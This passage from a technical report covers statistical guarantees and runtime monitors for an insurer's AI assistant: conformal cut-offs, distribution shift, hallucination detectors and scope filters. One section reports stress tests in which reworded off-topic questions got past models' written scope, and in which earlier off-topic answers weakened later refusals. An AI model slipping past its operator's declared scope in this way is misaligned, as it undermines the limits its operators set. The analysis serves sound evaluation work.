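An error rate of this kind doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is right. Mohandas notes that the guarantees are averages over inputs, and that some questions carry a much higher risk than others. If the assistant always gives the old flood limit, customers who ask about it get a wrong answer, even if the overall error rate is below 2%. Mohandas proposes generating many answers to each question and testing whether their error rate is acceptable before delivering one. But this requires a program that can check each answer at runtime, and a system with such a program could check the answer it was about to deliver.

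The guarantees don't ensure equal error rates across groups of customers either. Suppose the insurer delivers 9,000 answers a day and 180 of them, exactly 2%, are wrong. If 900 of the answers go to customers writing in a second language and 72 of those are wrong, their error rate is 8%. The other customers receive 8,100 answers with 108 errors, a rate of 1.3%. The insurer meets its overall target, although customers writing in a second language get wrong answers six times as often as the others.

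The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues can control several error rates at once, so the insurer could require at most 2% in each group, but it would need enough graded answers from each. If second-language customers make up a tenth of the calibration set, about 90 of the 900 delivered calibration answers are theirs. Even if all 90 were right, the exact upper bound on the group's error rate would be 2.5%, so the insurer couldn't certify its target for them without grading more of their answers.

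## What happens to detectors and guarantees when the inputs change

Every calibrated cut-off depends on future questions resembling those in the calibration set. They should cover the same subjects in the same proportions, and each kind of question should have the same chance of a wrong answer. A single event, such as a storm, can change either of these.

Suppose the insurer's cut-off delivers 900 of the 1,000 graded responses, and 12 of those are wrong, which just passes the 2% target. Of the 900, 100 are about floods, with 4 errors, and 800 are about other subjects, with 8 errors. Then a storm hits, and two-thirds of the delivered answers concern floods:

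| | Flood answers (wrong) | Other answers (wrong) | Error rate among delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,000 (40) | 8,000 (80) | 1.3% |
| After the storm | 6,000 (240) | 3,000 (30) | 3.0% |

With the same assistant, detector and cut-off, the error rate exceeds 2% when flood answers make up more than a third of the total.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the chance of error on any given question doesn't. In label shift, some right answers become more or less common, for example when far more messages than usual belong in the "new claim" category. A new policy wording is a different problem because it changes the right answer to the same question.

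After any such change, the insurer needs to check whether the detector still ranks wrong answers above right ones, by grading a sample of the new answers and computing the AUROC on it. If it does, a stricter cut-off can bring the error rate down. If it doesn't, no cut-off will help, and the insurer needs a different detector.

### Detectors on new kinds of question

Studies disagree on whether detectors still rank wrong answers as riskier than right ones when the inputs change. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied "hallucination neurons", a set of less than 0.1% of a model's neurons whose activity predicts wrong answers. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in six fields (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code). Classifiers trained on one field averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on that field but only 0.563 on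 the others. Some did worse than guessing. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually rated right answers as riskier than wrong ones.

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a small network that reads a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on one of four question sets and tested it on the others. The AUROC was mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 when the network read only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also read the answer. They conclude that an operator can train one detector and use it on diverse questions without retraining.

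That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because three of the four sets contain open factual questions, so the new questions were much like the old ones. Vaddi and Vaddi changed both the field and the task. Their models had to judge the sentiment of financial news, find vulnerable code and decide whether an act was wrong. Their best transfers, at about 0.7, were between law and science, and both tasks involve choosing from a list of options.

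The detectors also differ in how much of the model they read and how much training data they had. Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers select a few neurons from hundreds of thousands, using at most 1,000 questions per field, while the DRIFT network reads a whole layer and was trained on 6,000 to 99,000 questions per set. Some of Vaddi and Vaddi's test sets had as few as 26 answers, so the 0.210 may be partly due to chance, but the average covers 150 transfers and is more reliable. Neither study varied the task and the detector separately, so it isn't clear which matters more.

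The insurer could reasonably expect a probe trained on home-insurance questions to work on travel insurance, but not on payout calculations. Published figures may not carry over to its assistant either. In *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of 22 detection methods, trained probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 on one collection of answers. On RAGTruth, where models answer from documents as the insurer's assistant does, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

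### Detectors on a new model

Replacing the model does more damage than changing the questions. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, tested the two changes separately, using eight open models and seven benchmarks that ranged from trivia to code and tool use. The table gives average AUROCs:

| Detector | New model family | New benchmark, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary trained detectors | 0.50–0.52 | 0.64–0.68 |
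| InterrogateLLM, which needs no training | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CHORD | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Ordinary hidden-state detectors fail on a new model because the numbers in a hidden state have no common meaning across models. The 500th number in a Llama model's hidden state needn't correspond to the 500th in a Qwen model's. CHORD instead uses relations, such as the distance between the hidden states of two tokens or two layers. During training, it repeatedly holds out one model and favours changes that also improve detection on that model.

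Deng and colleagues did not test a new model and a new benchmark together, and they note that the two tests also used different training data. Still, the gap is large enough that the insurer should retrain any probe when it replaces the model the probe reads. Obeso and colleagues' probes lost little accuracy on other models' text because the model reading the text stayed the same.

### Cut-offs that no longer fit

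A detector can still rank answers as well as before while its scores become too high or too low. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data. One detector trained on RAGTruth, where errors are relatively rare, predicted too few errors on other datasets, while another predicted too many on datasets where most answers were correct.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested cut-offs certified for a 10% error target in nine changed environments, three times each. The models choose from a list of options, for example to sort a bank customer's message into one of 77 categories. On the smaller of two Qwen models, the error rate exceeded the target in 15 of 27 tests with a score based only on the highest option probability. With a learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, it exceeded the target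 in 5, although the two scores ranked errors almost equally well. This is probably because a top probability of 0.6 means something different with 4 options than with 77.

On two of the sets, no confidence cut-off could have helped the small model. Even among the 5% of decisions it was most confident about, 30% to 60% were wrong.

One remedy for a changing mix of questions is to set a separate cut-off for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this by increasing the share of hard questions. A single cut-off exceeded its error limit in 31% to 39% of trials, while group cut-offs stayed at or near the limit. But group cut-offs can also greatly reduce how many questions get answered. In another of the paper's comparisons, dividing questions by subject and difficulty reduced the share answered from 85% to 48%.

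Kotte moved fixed cut-offs to entirely different data, from news articles to social media or Wikipedia, and from trivia to Google searches. The average loss among delivered outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers, and the system delivered almost nothing in the other two. On the Google searches, the score still sorted one model's answers to some extent, since the delivered answers had an error rate of 44%, compared with 75% for all its answers. In one of the Wikipedia transfers, the score seems to have failed to sort the outputs, since the delivered ones were slightly worse than average.

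These transfers are a harsh test because the base error rates were 40% to 84%. Even a perfect detector would have had to withhold at least 33% to 82% of outputs to bring the error rate down to 10%. Kotte could certify almost nothing at 10% even on the original news and trivia data, so most of these cut-offs probably never had a valid certificate. The results are good evidence that a cut-off doesn't carry over to much harder data, but little evidence of how long a valid certificate lasts under milder changes.

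### Reweighting old grades

Under covariate shift, the insurer can estimate the new error rate without grading anything new. Flood answers were one-ninth of the delivered calibration answers and are now two-thirds, so each one should count 6 times. Answers on other subjects fell from eight-ninths to one-third, so each should count 0.375 times. The weighted number of errors is:

4 × 6 + 8 × 0.375 = 27

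That is 27 in 900, or 3%, the same as the rate after the storm. But this estimate depends mostly on the 100 flood answers. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 218, so the 900 weighted answers give an estimate only about as precise as 218 unweighted answers would.

Reweighting requires sorting the new questions by subject but not grading them. However, it assumes that the system is as likely as before to answer each kind of question wrongly, and that the calibration set includes every kind that now arrives. The first assumption fails when the flood wording changes, and the second fails when questions arrive about a new pet policy.

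The weights are also rarely known exactly. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study an operator that promises both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of questions answered. Graded old examples determine how precisely the operator can check the error rate, and ungraded new questions do the same for the share answered. The researchers prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no amount of data is enough to certify both promises reliably in every case.

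The proposed solution is to divide questions into groups in advance and assume that the weight is constant within each group. This method certified only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, compared with 583 when the researchers supplied the exact weights. Neither version issued a wrong certificate. A simpler method that plugged in estimated values had significant violations in 662 settings.

### Adjusting the cut-off after each error

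If outcomes arrive quickly, the operator can keep correcting the cut-off. Gibbs and Candès introduced this idea in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference, which, as *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) explains, changes its target level according to whether recent predictions were right. A version for the insurer can move the cut-off τ directly:

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here e is 1 if the system delivered a wrong answer to question t and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The insurer delivers answers with detector scores at or below the cut-off τ, so an error should lower τ. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers τ by 0.0098, and any other outcome raises it by 0.0002. The cut-off therefore stays level when one question in 50 gets a wrong answer.

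Adding up the changes over T questions gives:

average of e = α + (τ_start − τ_end) / (γT)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the system delivers nothing once τ is below 0, so the average can exceed α by only about 1/(γT), however the questions change. That is one percentage point after 10,000 questions and a tenth of a point after 100,000. But this limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of delivered answers. Updating the cut-off only after delivered answers would control the error rate among them, but once the cut-off was too strict to deliver anything, it could never loosen.

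Kotte tried adaptive updating on the same 16 transfers and reports that it also missed the target in 14 of them, whatever the step size. However, the published rule has the wrong sign. Kotte's scores are higher for more reliable outputs, and the system delivers an output if its score is at or above a cut-off λ, so λ should rise after an error. Kotte's equation 2, λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − eₜ), and the pseudocode both lower it, so the system delivers more outputs after errors. Withheld outputs count as having no loss, so they raise λ until the system delivers nothing.

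The results look like those of a rule that runs to one extreme or the other. Eight of the 16 runs withheld 10% of outputs or less, even though the average loss on their data sets was at least 0.45. Another five withheld 75% or more. On social media posts, the run with Qwen2.5-3B withheld 1% of outputs, and the average loss on the rest was 0.53. The correct rule, with Kotte's step size of 0.01, would have kept the average loss per post below about 0.18 over the data set's 1,287 posts, provided that its strictest setting withheld every output.

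The 14 failures are therefore not evidence against adaptive updating. Kotte's paper gives the same rule for gradual changes, so its finding that updating reduced the share of failures from 60% to 4% in that case is equally doubtful. A corrected rule would still have to withhold most outputs on data this hard.

### Monitoring that stays valid at every moment

An insurer that computes a new 90% confidence bound every week has 52 chances a year to be misled by luck. Anytime-valid methods avoid this by limiting the chance of even one false result over the whole period. The betting game used for certification can also work as an alarm if the stake grows with each error instead. After each graded delivered answer, a program multiplies the stake by:

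1 + κ(e − α)

With α = 0.02 and a bet size κ of 0.5, a wrong answer multiplies the stake by 1.49 and a right one by 0.99. If the true error rate stays at or below 2%, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so the insurer can check it after every answer and raise the alarm at 10. At the storm's error rate of 3%, the stake takes about 1,040 graded answers on average to reach 10, or six days if claims handlers grade 180 delivered answers a day.

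A period with few errors can delay the alarm. If the game had already run for a month at an error rate of 1.3%, the stake would have shrunk to almost nothing, and it would then need more than two months at 3% to reach 10. The insurer should therefore restart the game at fixed dates and divide the 10% among the restarts.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) has a variant that similarly retires old certificates at set times. It limits the error rate among delivered answers to α plus an allowance for drift and a margin that shrinks as more answers are delivered. The operator must choose the allowance, and the guarantee no longer applies if the actual drift exceeds it. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) combines continuous validity with reweighting but assumes the weights are given.

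Some changes can be detected without grading any answers. Saeed and colleagues compared how often a model chose each option in its latest 50 decisions with how often it had chosen that option before. This test detected 95% to 99% of the shifts in category frequencies, which detectors based on confidence or on the model's internal states had missed. But an alarm shows only that the mix of choices has changed, and the error rate may be the same as before.

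### Withheld answers and late labels

The methods need different kinds of feedback:

| Method | Main assumption | Feedback after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | New questions resemble the calibration set | None |
| Reweighting | Each kind of question keeps its chance of error | Ungraded questions |
| Adaptive updating | None about the questions | Prompt grades for delivered answers |
| Anytime-valid alarm | Graders check a random sample | Grades for delivered answers |
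| Anytime-valid choice of cut-off | Drift is limited, or the monitor sees all outcomes | Grades for withheld answers too |

When the insurer's system withholds an answer, a clerk writes a new one and nobody grades the assistant's draft. The insurer can therefore tell when its cut-off is too loose, because errors appear among the delivered answers, but it cannot tell when the cut-off is too strict. Most methods for updating a cut-off from feedback assume that the right answer always becomes known, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026).

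Kotte built a monitor that receives the outcome of every output, including withheld ones. It delivers outputs at the loosest cut-off whose running bound is within the target, and withholds everything if no cut-off qualifies. It had no violations on the 16 transfers. On easier data, it delivered 65% to 97% of outputs.

Kotte also argues that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary change using only the outcomes of delivered answers. In the proof, an adversary makes the first delivered answer wrong. But the same adversary would defeat a monitor that also received the outcomes of withheld answers, since it too must decide before the outcome is known, so the proof doesn't show that the missing feedback is what rules out a guarantee. Grading a random sample of withheld drafts is still useful in practice, because without it the insurer can't tell whether a looser cut-off would be safe.

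Grading only a sample also slows adaptation. If handlers grade 200 random questions a day and the program updates the cut-off using only those grades, the cut-off falls by about 0.014 a day during the storm, so a three-day storm would end before it had moved by 0.05. A larger step size would speed up adaptation, but at γ = 0.1 a single error would lower the cut-off by almost 0.1.

Labels for delivered answers can also arrive weeks or months late, as when a customer learns only after making a claim that burst pipes are excluded. Meanwhile, the system keeps delivering answers at the old cut-off. When labels showing errors arrive, the rule may keep tightening the cut-off for errors it has already dealt with. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns of this overshoot.

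If labels arrive late but within a known maximum delay, the guarantee still holds in a weaker form. With a delay of D questions, up to D more wrong answers can go out before the rule reacts, so the average error rate can exceed α by roughly a further D/T. For the insurer, a one-week delay could add up to 1.9 percentage points to the error rate over a year. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) suggests running several copies of the procedure in turn, so each copy gets its label before its next decision.

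Complaints are a poor substitute for grades because customers are more likely to report wrong answers than right ones. If the insurer counted every answer without a complaint as right, it would loosen its cut-off before customers had noticed the errors. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a guarantee that still holds if errors come to light sooner than correct results, but it restricts which outcomes may fail to arrive before the deadline. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses the case where some labels never arrive because the operator can't keep track of every open case.

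### When to refuse a certificate

An operator should not certify an error rate for a new kind of question if it has no graded examples of that kind, if the detector's ranking on such questions is close to chance, or if meeting the target error rate would require withholding more answers than staff can handle. If the operator replaces the model or the right answers change, it should suspend the certificate until it has graded new examples.

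*Certify or Refuse* describes a procedure that either certifies a system or refuses to. The paper applies it to a system calibrated on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, and then moved to NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. The procedure refused to certify the system, without needing any grades for the news answers. A later analysis estimated that the system couldn't answer the required share of questions at the permitted error rate.

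A system that withholds every answer never exceeds its error target. Saeed and colleagues' full method never exceeded a 5% target in 54 tests on the two Qwen models, but it answered none of the changed inputs on the smaller model and only 1.4% on the larger one. They call this result vacuous. Operators should therefore report the share of questions answered alongside the error rate.

Refusal can apply to some subjects and not others. If the insurer had defined flood questions as a separate group before looking at the grades, it could test the two groups separately, allowing each test half the total failure probability. The other subjects, with 8 errors in 800 answers, have an upper bound of 1.8% and keep their certificate. Flood answers, with 4 errors in 100, fail, so they should go to a clerk first during the storm. To certify them again at 2%, the insurer would need a stricter cut-off and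 at least 149 newly graded flood answers below it, all correct.

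## Recognising requests and conditions outside the declared scope

A certified error rate applies only to the kinds of question that the operator calibrated on. The system therefore needs a way to recognise other kinds of question when they arrive. It can check whether the operator permits the request, whether the request is unusual, and whether the model gets it wrong.

### Three boundaries and four questions

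*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which a machine-learning component is "specifically designed to function as intended", including limits on environment, place and time of day. A request that the insurer's list rules out is outside the ODD, however good the answer is.

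The other two boundaries depend on the data and the model. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it doesn't come from the same distribution as the training data. If f(x) is the model's answer to an input x and Ω(x) is the right answer, x is out-of-model-scope (OMS) when:

f(x) ≠ Ω(x)

The insurer's assistant can give partly right answers, so a request counts as out of model scope (OMS) when the loss on the answer exceeds ε. Each upgrade moves the OMS boundary because the new model makes different errors, while the operational design domain (ODD) stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

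Four questions to the insurer's assistant show how the boundaries differ:

| Question and answer | Inside the ODD? | OOD? | OMS? | What the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is my flood limit? The assistant gives last year's. | Yes | No | Yes | An error detector or a check against the policy |
| Does my policy cover a beehive that blew over? Nobody has graded the answer. | Yes | Yes | Unknown | An OOD monitor |
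| Does it cover the telescope in my garden dome? The answer is right. | Yes | Yes | No | A check on the answer that can clear it |
| Must I declare a claim payment for tax? The answer is right. | No | No, because customers often ask | Yes, if the grader has the insurer's list | A scope monitor |

The beehive and telescope questions look equally unusual when they arrive, so an out-of-distribution monitor would flag both. The system can release the telescope answer without involving a clerk only if it also checks the answer, for example by comparing it with the policy.

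### Why unusual inputs are a poor guide to errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that testing how well a monitor recognises unusual inputs is a poor substitute for testing whether it catches errors. Many researchers test monitors the first way because they assume that a model works well on data like its training data and badly on anything else.

They object partly because "unusual" has no clear boundary. When they brightened photographs in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It isn't obvious at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution (OOD), but anyone with the correct labels can tell which ones the classifier got wrong.

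For their main experiment, the researchers paired each of three collections of labelled images with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three contained images they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images altered to fool the classifier. With two networks per collection, this gave 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejected every unusual image and accepted every ordinary one.

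Even this perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most scenarios with new kinds of object, which the classifier can't get right, because the classifier also misjudged ordinary images. With the altered images, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% depends on how common unusual inputs are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 7% of ordinary images and on every new kind of object. If half the images show new objects, a perfect OOD detector misses 6.5% of the errors. If only 1% do, it misses 87%. Most services are probably closer to the second case. For example, only 3% of the insurer's questions are outside its list, and five-sixths of its errors are on permitted subjects.

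Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The one that caught the largest share of errors didn't stand out at recognising unusual images, so a monitor's rank on one task doesn't reliably predict its rank on the other.

### Three monitors on a runway camera

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, after removing images outside the ODD. The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 other runways, including some outside the ODD.

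The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with the declared limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the image is) and number of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor read the values in the model's last layer for each runway the model had detected, and rejected the image if they fell outside the ranges seen in correct detections.

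The model was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The last column of this table is calculated from the published figures:

| Monitors | Wrong images rejected, as a share of all images | Right images rejected, as a share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
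| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because together they caught about half the errors. But the monitors rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors (8.2 of 20.2 percentage points). Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the model was still wrong 17.7% of the time.

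The ODD and OOD monitors hardly distinguished the images the model got right from those it got wrong. The model was wrong on 22% of the images that the ODD monitor rejected, barely more than on the whole test set. The declared landing limits describe where the designers intended the system to work, but the model made errors almost as often inside them as outside. Dario and colleagues say that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

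### Why an error detector still needs an OOD monitor

A good reply to Guérin and colleagues is that an unusual input may also mislead the error detector. Dario and colleagues' second experiment supports this. They added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to the test images, at three levels of severity.

At the heaviest noise level, the model was wrong on 82% of images. The OMS monitor rejected 13% of the images, but the model was wrong on only 36% of those, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught more errors. This is probably because the monitor examines the runways the model has detected and has little to examine when the model misses the runway. The OOD monitor rejected every image at this noise level.

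The OOD monitor rejected almost every image with light noise, although the model was still right on 68% of them. It rejected only 19% of images with a medium level of one kind of blur, even though the model was wrong on 39% of them. This was probably because the blur hardly changed the four properties the monitor measured.

Cut-offs are also less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 image monitors against nine kinds of unusual input. Cut-offs worked best when the researchers chose them using examples of the kind the monitor would face. When they had no such examples, adding the other eight kinds to the ordinary images brought no overall benefit. The insurer therefore can't expect to prepare its cut-off for beehives by adding random odd questions to the calibration set.

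An OOD monitor is therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust a detector score than for finding errors directly. If the beehive answer gets a low detector score, the insurer has little reason to be reassured, because it has never compared scores with graded answers on similar questions. It should check the answer against the policy or send it to a clerk.

### What European aviation guidance requires

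EASA published the second issue of its guidance on AI in March 2024 and proposed a third in June 2026. In November 2025, it also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) summarised this work for a conference of aviation authorities in September. The agency wants evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", and suggests that authorities ask applicants where the domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and how they detect misuse and changes in the data after launch.

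Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that the guidance identifies three things to monitor at runtime: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. They propose a monitor for the third, which flags an image when the model's internal features contain too little evidence of a runway. They also call such images "out-of-model-scope" (OMS), but they don't use the term to mean that the model's answer is wrong, so anyone comparing OMS monitors needs to know which definition applies.

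Developers must also show that their evidence covers the whole ODD (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*). Deriving an ODD for one model from a general description of an operation is harder. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on this step.

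### Writing a scope that a program can check

The program can flag a breach of a scope condition only if it has data to check that condition against. Dario and colleagues' ODD also required clear daylight and a fully visible runway, but their monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angle, because the image records contained no information about the weather.

The insurer could rewrite its scope so that each condition comes with a source of evidence:

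| Condition | What decides it at runtime |
|---|---|
| The customer has a home, motor or travel policy | The customer record |
| The calibration set covers this version of the policy wording | The version number |
| Graders have tested answers in this language | A language-detection program |
| The question concerns a permitted subject | A classifier or a language model |

The first two conditions are simple rules that an engineer can verify completely. The new flood wording would fail the second as soon as it took effect. The last condition needs judgement, so its wording matters most.

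For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote scopes for 21 assistants with specific purposes, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. Each scope states the assistant's role, what it may do, what it must refuse and what to reply when it refuses, and gives examples of good answers and refusals. Three people then used the scopes to classify the permitted test questions, and the researchers kept only the questions all three agreed on.

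The insurer could use the same exercise to find gaps in its wording. If three clerks with the list disagree about whether "My tree fell on next door's garage, what do I tell them?" is in scope, a classifier trained on their labels can't learn a consistent rule. The insurer could specify that the assistant may explain whether the customer's policy pays, but must refer questions about what the customer owes the neighbour. This exercise won't reveal uses that nobody thought to test.

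### Rules, distances and classifiers

The simplest way to filter requests by subject is with a list of words. A filter that blocks the word "tax" would reject a permitted question about the tax included in a premium, but miss "Do I have to tell the revenue office about my payout?"

A more flexible filter uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It measures how far a new request's embedding is from those of known permitted requests. A classifier learns to tell permitted requests from forbidden ones using examples of both. Both methods need only the request, so they can run before the assistant writes anything, and the insurer can run them on a small open model even if it rents the assistant's model through an API.

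*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a distance measure with a linear classifier that uses the hidden states of Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. In a test where only travel questions were permitted, the distance measure reached an AUROC of 0.86 and the classifier reached 1.00. At cut-offs that caught 95% of out-of-scope requests, the distance measure also rejected 75% of the permitted ones, while the classifier rejected none of them.

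The harder test used bank customers' messages from the Banking77 dataset, with 38 kinds of request permitted and 39 forbidden. The distance measure reached 0.67 and the classifier 0.96. But another table in the same paper gives a linear classifier only 0.45 on this split, which is worse than guessing. The insurer's most difficult cases are also close to the boundary, so it shouldn't count on reaching 0.96.

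Distance measures can also reject a permitted message because its wording is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues had a model paraphrase 500 permitted banking messages without changing what the customers wanted. At a cut-off meant to let permitted messages through, the distance measure rejected nearly all the paraphrases, while the linear classifier rejected 13%.

A filter can also learn from permitted requests alone, which helps because nobody can collect examples of everything that might arrive. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, do this by recording which of a model's internal features usually follow one another from layer to layer. Their method worked well on broad subjects, but with the smaller of two models it did much worse on a dataset with 150 narrowly defined kinds of request.

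### Setting the filter's cut-off and watching the stream

Li and colleagues set the cut-off with conformal prediction, using only permitted requests. The operator chooses β, the share of permitted requests it is willing to reject. With M calibration requests, the cut-off is roughly the score that a share β of them exceed, and the chance of rejecting a new permitted request is at most:

β + 1/(M + 1)

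With β = 5% and 999 permitted requests, the limit is 5.1%. Nobody has to grade answers, but the new permitted requests must resemble the old ones. The formula doesn't guarantee how many forbidden requests the filter will catch. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a distance measure had an AUROC of 0.84 but rejected none of the out-of-scope requests at the calibrated cut-off.

Even β = 5% could be too high for the insurer. It receives 9,700 permitted questions a day, so the filter could stop about 485 of them, more than the 300 questions that are actually outside the list. With β = 1%, the filter would stop about 97.

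The filter's decisions can also reveal a change in the stream of requests. Li and colleagues use a betting game like the one for monitoring error rates. With an expected rejection rate of 5% and a bet that the true rate is 20%, each rejection multiplies the stake by 4 and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.84. If the chance of rejection never exceeds 5%, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. It typically reaches that level within a few dozen requests if the rate rises to 20%.

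The insurer would have to adapt this, because 3% of its questions are always outside the list. If the filter rejected all of them and 5% of the permitted questions, the normal rejection rate would be about 8%, and the test should use that as its baseline. An alarm could mean, for example, that a rumour about pet insurance has brought in hundreds of new questions. The alarm would not show which individual requests to refuse.

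### How well language models keep to a written scope

Many operators write the scope into the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and rely on the model, rather than a separate filter, to refuse everything else. Lei and colleagues tested this with 20 open models, and with six closed models in English. Each of the 21 assistants received 50 permitted questions per language and 3,351 out-of-scope exam questions on subjects such as mathematics, first in plain form and then reworded to look like part of the assistant's subject.

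Their overall score combines the share of permitted questions accepted (A) with the average of the two refusal rates, for plain and reworded questions (R):

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

In Lei and colleagues' table, three capable open models missed an average of 12.24% of plain out-of-scope questions and 82.96% of reworded ones. Their headline result gives the second figure as 70.72%, but that is how many percentage points the models' refusal rate fell when the questions were reworded. Across all 12 open models in the main table, the averages were 30% for plain questions and 74% for reworded ones.

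The best closed models of 2025 did much better in English:

| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Reworded questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
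| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the results an operator would get today.

The combined score can also lead the insurer to choose the wrong model. If the rates for plain questions held for the insurer's questions, GPT-4o mini would refuse about 3,400 permitted questions a day. Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse only about 10, but it would answer 276 of the 300 questions it should refer. Which model is worse depends on how much a refusal and a forbidden answer each harm the insurer, so the insurer needs to look at the rates separately.

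A short reminder after the user's question, telling the model to return to its system prompt, helped some models a lot. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate for reworded questions rose from 4% to 85%, and it still accepted 98% of permitted questions. But with the same reminder, Gemma-3 27B's acceptance rate for permitted questions fell from 74% to 37%.

Answering one out-of-scope question can also make a model less likely to refuse later ones. In a test with a personnel assistant, Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain out-of-scope questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53% after it had answered a reworded one. A separate filter that checks each request on its own avoids this problem, though it may not be able to interpret a follow-up such as "And what about my wife's?"

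Exam questions are much easier to recognise as off-topic than most of the forbidden questions the insurer is worried about. A harder test would use pairs of questions that differ only in what makes one of them forbidden, such as "Will my policy pay for next door's garage?" and "Do I have to pay for next door's garage?" If clerks wrote a random selection of such pairs and the filter caught all 114 forbidden questions, the insurer could be 90% confident, by the exact binomial bound, that the filter misses no more than 2% of forbidden questions of this kind.

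## Acting on a flag in conversations and in multi-step tasks

A flag is useful only if it changes what happens to the answer. When a detector, a source check or a scope filter flags an answer, the insurer can withhold it, have the assistant try again, delete the doubtful claim, add a warning, or send the question to a stronger model or a clerk.

Retrying helps when the error was random, but the assistant that has learned the old flood limit will probably repeat it. Retrying can also let a wrong answer past the detector. Suppose the assistant always gets a certain question wrong, and the detector misses 20% of wrong answers. If a program makes up to five attempts and delivers the first answer that isn't flagged, the customer gets a wrong answer 67% of the time, assuming the detector's misses are independent. The insurer calibrated its cut-off on first attempts, so it would have to recalibrate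 with retries included.

Deleting a claim works if the rest of the answer doesn't depend on it. A program can safely remove a doubtful deadline for sending photographs. But if the answer is "You are covered for theft from your car, provided it was locked", deleting the condition turns a correct answer into a misleading one.

A stronger model can correct many errors, but it may share some of the first model's mistakes, so it should receive the current policy wording along with the question.

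### Choosing a response by its cost

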